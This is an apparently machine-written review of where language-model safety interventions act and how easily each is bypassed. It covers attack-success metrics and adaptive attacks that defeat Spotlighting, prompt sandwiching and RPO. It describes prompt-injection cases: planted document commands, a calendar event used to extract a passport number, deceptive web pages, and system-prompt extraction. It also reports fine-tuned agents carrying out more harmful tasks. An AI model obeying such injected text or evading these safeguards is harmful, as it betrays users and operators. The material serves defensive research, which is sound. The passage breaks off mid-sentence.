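# Prompt, soft prompt, attention, residual stream or weights: how the place of a safety intervention affects how easily it is bypassed

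## Levels of intervention, kinds of attacker and measures of robustness

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a vast amount of writing, and picks up knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. A *safety intervention* is a change that developers make to the model, or to the text that goes into it, meant to make it refuse requests for such help or avoid harmful answers. Users who try to get round the intervention are *jailbreaking* the model. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email.

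Safety interventions can act in five places, called *levels* here. The simplest interventions add a few sentences of instruction before the user's message. Others add learned vectors at the input, act on the attention heads, act on the activations that pass from layer to layer, or alter the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. The level determines who can reach the intervention and may also affect how easily an attacker can bypass it.

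### One request on its way through the model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account. The operator (the company that runs the chatbot) has usually put text before this message. This *system prompt* may list subjects to refuse. Software joins the two texts, cuts the result into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up each token's *embedding* in a table. An embedding is a learned vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The model then works only with vectors.

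Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often dozens. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. For instance, a head at the end of the request might bring forward the information from "neighbour's" that the account belongs to somebody else. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block (MLP in the formulas below), which processes each position separately.

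Heads and feed-forward blocks do not overwrite the vectors they read. They add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now standard description, in which each token position carries a running vector, the *residual stream*. The embedding starts the stream and every layer adds its output. For layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the update as

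$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)).$$

This is a simplification. Real layers also normalise the vectors, and in many models the feed-forward block reads the stream only after the heads have written to it. The addition is the part that matters here. After $L$ layers the stream holds the embedding plus everything that the layers have contributed:

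$$r_L(t) = r_0(t) + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left[\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t))\right].$$

The output of any component can therefore influence any later component, even one many layers further on, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token based on those scores, appends it and runs the model again. Mechanically, a refusal results from high scores for tokens that begin an apology.

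Each level changes a different part of this computation. A system prompt changes which tokens sit at the first positions, so its author can choose only among vectors in the embedding table. A *soft prompt* puts trained vectors at those positions, and these need not correspond to any words. An intervention on attention changes the term $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$, for example by strengthening certain heads. *Steering* replaces the residual stream $r_\ell(t)$ with $r_\ell(t) + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the change. One candidate for $v$ is the refusal direction, which separates requests that a model refuses from those it answers. A change to the weights alters the functions $\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\mathrm{MLP}$ themselves and applies to every input.

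Changing the weights usually means *fine-tuning*, further training on a chosen set of examples. Updating every weight is expensive, so many people use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices share an inner dimension of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning therefore takes few resources for both developers and attackers.

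Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare these ways of adapting a model and observe that fine-tuning is hard to reverse, whereas methods that leave the weights unchanged are easy to remove. Easy removal is convenient for developers but is also a weakness, because anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave out the system prompt or the steering vector. Some methods combine levels by training the weights to change what happens at particular heads or in the residual stream. The resulting change is in the weights, so nobody can simply leave it out.

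### Three kinds of access

Most attackers can only send text. A second kind can also use a provider's fine-tuning service, where they upload examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model that they can use without holding its weights. A third kind has the weights, usually because the developer published them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for such tampering, mainly distinguishes open-weight models, which allow unrestricted changes to weights and internal representations, from closed models, which allow at most the fine-tuning that the provider carries out.

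| Level | Sending text | Using a fine-tuning service | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Own message; the system prompt only where the provider lets customers write it | Same as for sending text | Everything |
| Soft prompt | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| Attention heads | Nothing | Only as a result of training | Everything |
| Residual stream | Nothing | Only as a result of training | Everything |
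| Weights | Nothing | Through training on data that the provider accepts | Everything |

The table covers only direct alteration. Each token a user types starts its own residual stream, and attention heads carry its contents to later positions, so the text influences every layer even though the user cannot edit any of them. Evading an intervention can therefore require different access from removing it. For example, an attacker may get round a steering vector by finding words that move the residual stream to where the vector has little effect.

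Attackers who send text also differ in what they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only the generated answer, those who also see the model's scores for possible tokens, and "white-box" attackers, who know the weights and can compute how a small change of input would shift any internal value. White-box attackers can use that knowledge to write better prompts without changing the weights. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies with experiments of its own, treats fine-tuning and weight edits as separate threats because they need far more control than a chat window gives and may damage the model's ordinary abilities.

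### Four tests of an intervention

The most common test is the adversarial prompt, a harmful request that an attacker has reworded, disguised or surrounded with other text. The second is fine-tuning. An attacker may fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, and a few harmful examples can be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary training on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability, so a customer can weaken a safeguard by accident.

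A third test is distribution shift, meaning inputs unlike those the developers used to build or tune the intervention, such as a new language or style of attack. *SoK*, another review, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), classifies attacks that span many turns of conversation separately from those that exploit weaknesses such as poor handling of some languages. The kind of request can also change. Hong and colleagues list attacks that get a model to write into a software tool call what it would refuse to write in chat. Many experiments leave part of this untested. Hong and colleagues' comparison of 20 attacks and nine defences uses only single-turn exchanges, and Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune.

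The fourth test is *capability cost*, the loss in ordinary performance that an intervention causes. It includes *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, which researchers measure with safe prompts that may resemble unsafe ones. Scores on harmful requests alone are not enough, because a model that refuses everything would get perfect scores but be useless.

Hong and colleagues' measurements show that a defence can make a model much less useful, and that a single measure can easily miss the damage. One defence, a crude phrase filter on the model's output, sits outside the model and so at none of the five levels. On six hosted models, it cut the average rate of successful attacks from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 percentage points and refusals of harmless open-ended requests rose by 29.5 points. A second defence, which reconstructs the prompt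 before the model answers it, raised those refusals by only 2.6 points but reduced the models' success at following checkable instructions by 60 points, so counting refusals alone would have missed nearly all of the damage. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage too. On five open-weight models, a third defence slightly raised accuracy on these tests but reduced success at following instructions by 13.9 points.

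### What an attack success rate measures

The usual yardstick for the first three tests is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of injected instructions, with which the model complies. In a typical jailbreak study the attacker gets up to $K$ answers to each of $n$ requests, and a judge $J$, often another language model, marks each answer as a success (1) or a failure (0). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the result as

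$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{some answer } t \le K \text{ to request } i \text{ has } J = 1\right].$$

The formula counts requests for which at least one try succeeds, so one success in a hundred tries scores the same as a hundred successes. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, this chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392.

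The second of those figures comes from an earlier study that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One attack in that study scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request and the second on a single answer. In their own experiment, they gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, each of 160 requests 50 times, with the randomness turned up and no jailbreak. The ASR was 83%, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its strongest attack on that model, though with a different judge.

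How answers are judged matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Under a stricter judge, the rate was 2.7%. They also read 50 answers from one model that a scoring program had selected, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

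That stricter judge followed the rules of StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, devised because existing measures gave credit for any answer that was not a refusal. Their *StrongREJECT score* runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1. The judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and these ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A non-refusing answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.5. Compared with the ratings of five human labellers on 1,361 answers, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on the same scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01.

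A high StrongREJECT score does not always mean that a model gives useful help, because an attack can remove a model's refusals while also damaging its knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B purely to raise its score, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would score as dangerous but be of little help to a criminal, so they set a limit on capability loss in their main results. The score also rewards answers that sound convincing, even if they are wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) addresses this by asking questions with known answers and measuring how much accuracy a model loses after a successful jailbreak. Defenders should not count on that loss, which averaged 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu,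 Wang and colleagues, 2026).

A low ASR can also be mistaken for robustness when it reflects a model's limited ability. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, complied with 55.2% of harmful requests when Hong and colleagues put them plainly, but with an average of 24.8% under 16 different attacks. The model often could not understand the disguised requests, so the ASR may well be higher in a more capable model.

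### Static and adaptive attacks

Measured robustness also depends on whether the attack is static or adaptive. A *static attack* comes from a fixed set assembled without regard to the defence under test. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker targets that particular defence and revises the attack in response to what fails. Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The ASR rose above 90% for most of the defences.

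A gap of that size is understandable, because designers know the published attacks and can block them fairly easily, while a real attacker chooses an attack after the defence is in place. A static ASR therefore measures only how well old attacks work, and an adaptive ASR comes closer to measuring the threat from a real attacker. The adaptive figure is still only a lower bound, because an attacker with more skill or resources might do better. It also doesn't measure how much work the attack took. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

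They also warn that their figures do not rank the 12 defences, because they tested each defence on its original benchmark. The warning applies far beyond their study. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two ASRs should be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. The choice of requests can make an ASR inaccurate. Of ten "political" requests in one well-known set, they judged only one to be a clear violation of the policy it was supposed to break. Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison, even when the judge is equally accurate overall for both models. In a worked example, two models both comply half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the errors are mostly false alarms for one model and mostly misses for the other.

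Hong and colleagues conclude that two results are directly comparable only if the model, attack, defence, requests, judge and relevant settings all match. Papers that study interventions at different levels almost never meet this condition. If one paper reports a 10% attack success rate for a steering method and another reports 30% for a system prompt, readers can infer almost nothing about which is safer. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that apply several interventions to the same model and test them against the same attacks.

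### Depth or access

The levels run from prompts, which users can add text next to, to attention and the residual stream, which users can only influence, and then to the weights, which define the model. There is a reasonable argument that protection grows in that order. A system prompt has no special status over the user's text, since both are tokens in the same sequence. By the middle layers, many wordings of the email request may have turned into similar vectors, so an intervention there would not have to anticipate the wording.

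The rival view is that a deeper intervention is harder to remove only because the attacker needs more access, and that it is no harder to evade. Input text affects every layer, so wherever the intervention is placed, an attacker who can keep trying may find wording that evades it, and an attacker with the weights can undo it.

The two views predict different ASRs when the attacker can only send text, the attacks are adaptive and the interventions reduce capability equally. If deeper interventions are harder to bypass, ASR should fall as the intervention moves from the prompt towards the weights. If only the attacker's access matters, ASR should stay roughly constant, with large differences appearing once the attacker can fine-tune or edit the model. These predictions are hard to test cleanly because interventions at different levels rarely receive equal effort. A system prompt may be one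 paragraph written in an afternoon, while a change to the weights may draw on thousands of training examples, so a gap in ASR between them could reflect the examples as much as the level.

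## Safety instructions in the system prompt

The easiest safety intervention is to add a few sentences to the system prompt. An operator who wants a chatbot to refuse help with break-ins writes that rule there, and it applies from the next conversation on, with no training or change to the weights. This makes the system prompt a natural baseline for the other levels, since a deeper intervention that resists attack no better than a paragraph of instructions is hardly worth the extra work.

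### How an instruction acts

A language model has no separate component that checks its answer against its instructions. If $s$ is the system prompt and $u$ the user's message, the model gives an answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability

$$p(y\mid s,u)=\prod_{i} p(y_i\mid s,u,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The system prompt $s$ appears only in the condition, to the right of the bar, alongside the user's message $u$. A good instruction makes the opening tokens of a refusal more likely after a harmful request, but other tokens remain possible, and the attacker chooses $u$ after the operator has fixed $s$. Chat software marks where the system prompt ends, and developers train models to give it priority over what follows, but this priority is a learned tendency that the right input can outweigh.

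*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares language models to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so people who could imitate the tones made free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do that for a language model. They also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, on 1,000 documents, each with a planted command to drop the task and reply with one keyword. When asked to summarise the documents, the model followed the planted command about 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference.

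### Three ways to strengthen it

Hines and colleagues proposed a remedy called *spotlighting*, which alters untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The operator's software can put special symbols before and after the document (delimiting), put a symbol between its words (datamarking), or convert the whole document into a code such as base64, which capable models can read (encoding). The system prompt then explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any marked text. On the summarising task, delimiting roughly halved GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

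Hines and colleagues still advised against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbols can include them in the attack. For datamarking, they suggested a new random marker for each request. An attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing a marker of $k$ characters drawn from a set of $N$. This addresses forgery, but the model can still follow an instruction that carries the correct marker.

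*Prompt sandwiching* leaves the document alone and repeats the user's request after it, so that the model reads the real task last.

Both methods are mainly for prompt injection. *Robust Prompt Optimization* (RPO) is for jailbreaks, and an algorithm writes the text. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, searched for a string of 20 tokens that the operator's software would add after every user message. Simplified a little, the string $s$ should solve

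$$\min_{s}\;-\log p(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid \tilde{x},s),\qquad \tilde{x}=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal{A}}\;-\log p(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x,s).$$

The algorithm alternates between the two expressions. It uses the second to pick, from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of available jailbreaks, the one that works best against the current string. It then uses the first to adjust the string so that a refusal is as likely as possible under that jailbreak.

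Zhou and colleagues optimised the string on Llama 2 with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and it also worked on other models of the time. One of the jailbreaks was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, RPO cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna, an early open-weight model. When attackers could optimise against the finished string, the Vicuna figure rose only to 20%. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, however, protection may weaken against an attacker stronger than those in $\mathcal{A}$.

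### The adaptive test of October 2025

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including all three of these methods. Of the other nine, three rely on training, four are separate detectors that screen text for attacks, and two depend on a secret that the attacker is not supposed to know. The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient methods need the model's internals, reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own results, and automated search has a language model vary the most promising attempts. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The researchers tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to work against it.

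They tested Spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant handles messages, calendars and travel while attackers plant instructions in what it reads. The benchmark's own static attacks had attack success rates (ASRs) as low as 1%. Their adaptive search raised the ASR above 95% for both defences. The results for individual models are less uniform than these figures. Each table cell gives the static ASR followed by the adaptive ASR.

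| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |

The 1% figure is for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections. Attacks on it succeeded only 5% of the time without a prompt defence, so most of its apparent robustness was already in the weights. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks still succeeded more than a fifth of the time with either prompt defence.

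The defences did not make the attacker work much harder either. Among the searches that succeeded, the median number of queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 without a defence and 14 with either Spotlighting or sandwiching. The exception is GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the adaptive ASR from 75% to 47% and raised the median from 58 queries to 73.5. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would break this model too, but they did not test this.

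A safety prompt may mostly strengthen whatever resistance a model already has. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is true of RPO, which lowered the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks against Vicuna only from 79% to 70%. Vicuna had little safety training, so the added string had little resistance to strengthen.

Human contestants also bypassed these defenses, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. The share of submissions that worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with Spotlighting than without it (43.7% against 28.8%), while for Grok 4 it fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. Those figures come from one scenario and from contestants of very mixed skill, so they are weak evidence about any single model. Across 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, and the search succeeded in 69%.

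RPO did no better. On HarmBench, reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 98% against it and gradient methods reached 96%. Zhou and colleagues' own adaptive attacks had reached at most 20%, but on a different set of harmful requests. Defences that work through training, including circuit breakers, also fell to adaptive attacks, as did the detectors, although the search reached only 71% against one detector on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences, and an ASR of 98% for RPO and 96% for a trained defence does not show that training protects better.

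The study's results on Spotlighting are also limited by the version it tested, which it describes as using delimiters, the variant that Hines and colleagues had advised against.

### Position in the prompt

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, May 2025) tested a form of Spotlighting, close to datamarking, that places markers throughout the untrusted text. The attacker used a shared calendar event to try to make Gemini 2.0 reveal the user's passport number. Spotlighting helped only marginally, even against attacks made for the undefended model. A description of prompt injection with worked examples did little better.

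A warning not to reveal private information was much more effective than the description with examples. Shi and colleagues think this is mainly because the description came before the untrusted text, whereas the warning came after it, immediately before the model's reply. The operator can always put a warning there, since its software assembles the prompt.

A defence's position did not generally protect it from adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on eight defences, and in 16 of the 24 pairings the adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one. They suspect that in the other eight pairings the defence gave the attacker's optimiser a poor signal but did not make the model more robust.

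### Nine configurations and an output filter

How long the attacker keeps trying also matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An adaptive attacker then targeted the model for up to 500 rounds of ten messages. The attacker and defender both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

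Of the nine configurations, the one with no defence leaked its whole system prompt within 25 rounds. A filter on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds before a near-complete leak, plain security rules lasted 49, and delimiters 84. Telling the model that the system prompt outranks the user held for 247 rounds, and putting security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt held for 277. Deep and colleagues call this a sandwich defence, but it repeats the operator's rules, not the user's task. After 25 rounds the sandwich defence had leaked no more than a fragment of the instructions, so it would have passed a short test.

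The two configurations with an output filter were the only ones that never leaked. The filter is ordinary code outside the model that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt. No attack got past it in six runs of 500 rounds. The paper counts 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks each make 30,000. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code must enforce security boundaries, because attackers target the model itself.

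One of the paper's own results is more favourable to the other defences. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30. Together, the prompt defences and the input filter kept all three secrets from appearing in plain form.

The task was also unusually well suited to a filter, because an operator knows the exact strings that must not get out and code can search for them. Harmful answers in general can't all be listed in advance, and the crude phrase filter in Hong and colleagues' comparison severely reduced the models' usefulness. Deep and colleagues also scored leaks by matching strings, so both the filter and the scoring could have missed a secret that the model had encoded or spelled out letter by letter. They tested only single messages, not conversations, and did not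 measure how often the filter blocks harmless replies. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

### What the instructions cost

Prompt defences usually reduce capability little, which is a fair reason to keep them even though they stop few determined attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 75.3% with Spotlighting and 73.2% with sandwiching. One of the detectors cut Gemini's rate to 39.2%. Spotlighting did lower Llama 3.3's rate, from 56.7% to 39.2%.

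Encoding is harder for a model to handle than the other variants. Hines and colleagues found that datamarking did not reduce performance on four language benchmarks, but encoding the text greatly reduced the performance of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made mistakes in decoding it. GPT-4 could handle most of the tasks.

RPO lowered no model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by more than two percentage points. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, GPT-3.5 fell from 8.32 to 7.81 and GPT-4 from 9.32 to 9.20. Zhou and colleagues saw no needless refusals, but the models sometimes remarked on the strange string at the end of a short message.

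The late warning in Shi and colleagues' tests, a rule against revealing private information, also gets in the way when a user wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. For that reason, they doubt that it would be easy to use in a real product.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a system prompt, though it cannot delete the prompt, which is not in the weights. In 2024 Lyu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning chat models on mathematics or medical data could make them more harmful. Their remedy was to fine-tune without the safety prompt and add it only when the model is in use.

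Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found similar damage in models that act on a user's behalf. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples of web browsing. Its success on ordinary web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, and the share of harmful web tasks it carried out rose from 23.8% to 61.9%. Before training, its refusals of harmful tasks always began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much more probability to tokens that begin the task.

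Their repair works directly on the formula above. The operator's software writes the first few tokens of the reply, and the model continues from there. When Hahm and colleagues started every reply with "I can't", the Llama agent refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% in coding.

They therefore built *Prefix Injection Guard* (PING), which searches for a better opening. A language model proposes 100 candidates over 20 rounds, and PING keeps the one with the best combined score for completing harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones. PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points. On every open-weight model they tried, PING produced more refusals than Lyu and colleagues' method.

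On the Llama web agent, optimised text at the start of the reply led to refusals of 79.4% of harmful tasks, but text optimised in the same way and placed at the end of the user's message led to refusals of only 14.3%. Text after the user's message worked better on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it raised refusals by 66 points. Hahm and colleagues put it there because Google hosts the model and they could not write the opening of its replies.

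These results come from fixed sets of harmful tasks, so they are closer to a static ASR than an adaptive one. They show that a prefix can offset accidental damage from fine-tuning, but an attacker who has the weights can run the model without the prefix.

### Unfamiliar requests and pages

RPO gave less protection when the requests changed. HarmBench includes kinds of request that the optimisation had not covered, such as copyright infringement, and on it RPO lowered GPT-4's average ASR across six attacks only from 19.2% to 15.7%. Four of those attacks were new to RPO, but PAIR was not, and its success rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, compared with a fall from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench. The two benchmarks use different methods to judge answers, which may explain some of the gap. Still, RPO's string seems to work better on the requests and models of its first test than against jailbreaking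 in general.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested web-browsing agents using Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. The malicious pages showed what looked like an ordinary security check, sign-in notice or permission request and hid the harmful destination. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of runs when the agent saw only screenshots and in 89.3% when it also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

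Three published warnings, which tell the agent to disregard injected instructions or ignore pop-ups, did not lower either figure, even though these attacks did not adapt to the warnings. With the warnings in place, the rates ranged from 89.4% to 98.7%. A warning about suspicious instructions helps little if the agent does not recognise them as suspicious.

Worked examples of cautious reasoning cut the screenshot agent's rate to 36.9%, because the agent dismissed pop-ups similar to those in the examples. The rate rose back to 69.8% once the attacker adapted the pages. The examples did not help the other agent, even before this change.

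### Grok in July 2025

An operator can also undo its own safeguards by accident. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic and other extremist remarks. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI traced this to an update in code "upstream of the @grok bot" and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update was live for 16 hours and left Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones. It also brought back deprecated instructions on how to interpret users' posts, according to a quotation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

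xAI had also edited Grok's public system prompt the weekend before. The new text, as PolitiFact reported, told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company's explanation blames the upstream update, not this edit, and it remains xAI's own account. If it is right, nobody attacked the model and nobody changed its weights. A few stale lines of text were enough to override whatever restraint training had given it.

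xAI repaired the damage as quickly as it had occurred, removing the old code and saying it would publish the new system prompt. Within days it had dealt with separate problems in Grok 4 by adjusting the prompts again, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks to the public, told Fortune (2025) that a prompt edit can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update.

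The edits did not shift Grok's answers on every topic. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive versions of the system prompt, and The Decoder reports that by 11 July the answers to more than half of them had moved to the political right. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

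## Learned soft prompts

Developers who want more freedom than written instructions allow can use a soft prompt, in which an algorithm sets the vectors directly.

### Training vectors while the weights stay frozen

Let $P$ be the soft prompt, $x$ the embeddings of a user's message and $y$ the answer that the developers want. In the simplest method, prompt tuning, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(P)=-\log p(y\mid [P;x]),$$

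where $[P;x]$ means that the vectors in $P$ come before those in $x$. Software calculates how a small change to each number in $P$ would affect the loss, adjusts all the numbers slightly and repeats this over many examples. The calculation runs back through every layer, but the weights do not change. If the operator leaves $P$ out, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

A soft prompt is easier to optimize than a prompt made of words, because training can adjust its vectors gradually and give them values that match no word. An algorithm that chooses words has to swap whole tokens, as RPO does, and see whether the result improves, because no token lies halfway between "refuse" and "decline". The drawbacks of a soft prompt are that nobody can read it to check it and that training it requires the weights, so only the provider can train one for a hosted model.

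### Directed Representation Optimization

*Directed Representation Optimization* (DRO), an early safety method of this kind, grew out of a study of why written safety prompts work. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, paired by verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The researchers put the questions to eight chat models from 2023, each with about seven billion weights, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the final layer.

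The models already separated harmful from harmless questions without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. The prompts moved both kinds of question in a direction that made refusal more likely. Llama 2 refused 4% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with its developer's own.

DRO tries to move only the harmful questions that way. It first uses principal component analysis to find the four directions in which the recorded vectors vary most, and makes them the columns of a matrix $V$. Within this small space it fits a logistic regression that predicts refusal. For a recorded vector $h$, the regression gives the score

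$$f(h)=w^\top V^\top(h-a)+b,$$

where $a$ centres the data and $w$ is the refusal direction. DRO then takes the embeddings of a written safety prompt as its starting point and trains them. If $h_0$ is the vector for a question under the original prompt and $h_P$ the vector under the trained one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma\big(f(h_P)-f(h_0)\big) & \text{for a harmful question,}\\ -\log\sigma\big(f(h_0)-f(h_P)\big) & \text{for a harmless one.}\end{cases}$$

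The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss raises the refusal score of harmful questions and lowers that of harmless ones. A similar loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, uses a regression that predicts harmfulness.

Both losses look at only four directions out of several thousand, so training could scramble everything else in the vector and spoil ordinary answers. To prevent this, DRO penalises movement in all the remaining directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. For vectors of $n$ numbers, the full objective is

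$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_r+\mathcal{L}_h+\beta\,\frac{\lVert U^\top(h_P-h_0)\rVert^2}{n},\qquad \beta=0.001.$$

On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the eight models complied with an average of 49.4% of requests without a safety prompt, 10.3% with a written one and 1.4% after DRO had trained that prompt. Training also reduced refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. General performance, measured as a win rate against an older model's answers, barely changed (62.5% before training and 63.5% after), but training without the penalty lowered it to 52.6%.

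Ordinary prompt tuning on the same 200 questions did worse, with 6.8% compliance and a win rate of 56.3%. Both methods train vectors in the same place, so the difference comes from the training objective.

Zheng and colleagues also tested one jailbreak, which adds a string of tokens to each request. Compliance was 13.3% with the written prompt and 3.1% with DRO. But the attack was static, because its strings came from attacking Llama 2 without DRO's vectors. DRO's vectors also stayed close to the embeddings of real words. In 18 of 24 trained prompts, the word nearest to each vector was still the original word.

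### The Safety Operator

Two years later, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, compared DRO with a method of their own. They look at the vector that enters a feed-forward block at the last token before the answer. Call it $A_{\text{clean}}$ without the safety instruction and $A_{\text{safe}}$ with it. The instruction then has the same effect as multiplying $A_{\text{clean}}$ by the matrix

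$$S=I+\frac{(A_{\text{safe}}-A_{\text{clean}})A_{\text{clean}}^\top}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2}.$$

This matrix, the *Safety Operator*, has at most one eigenvalue other than 1:

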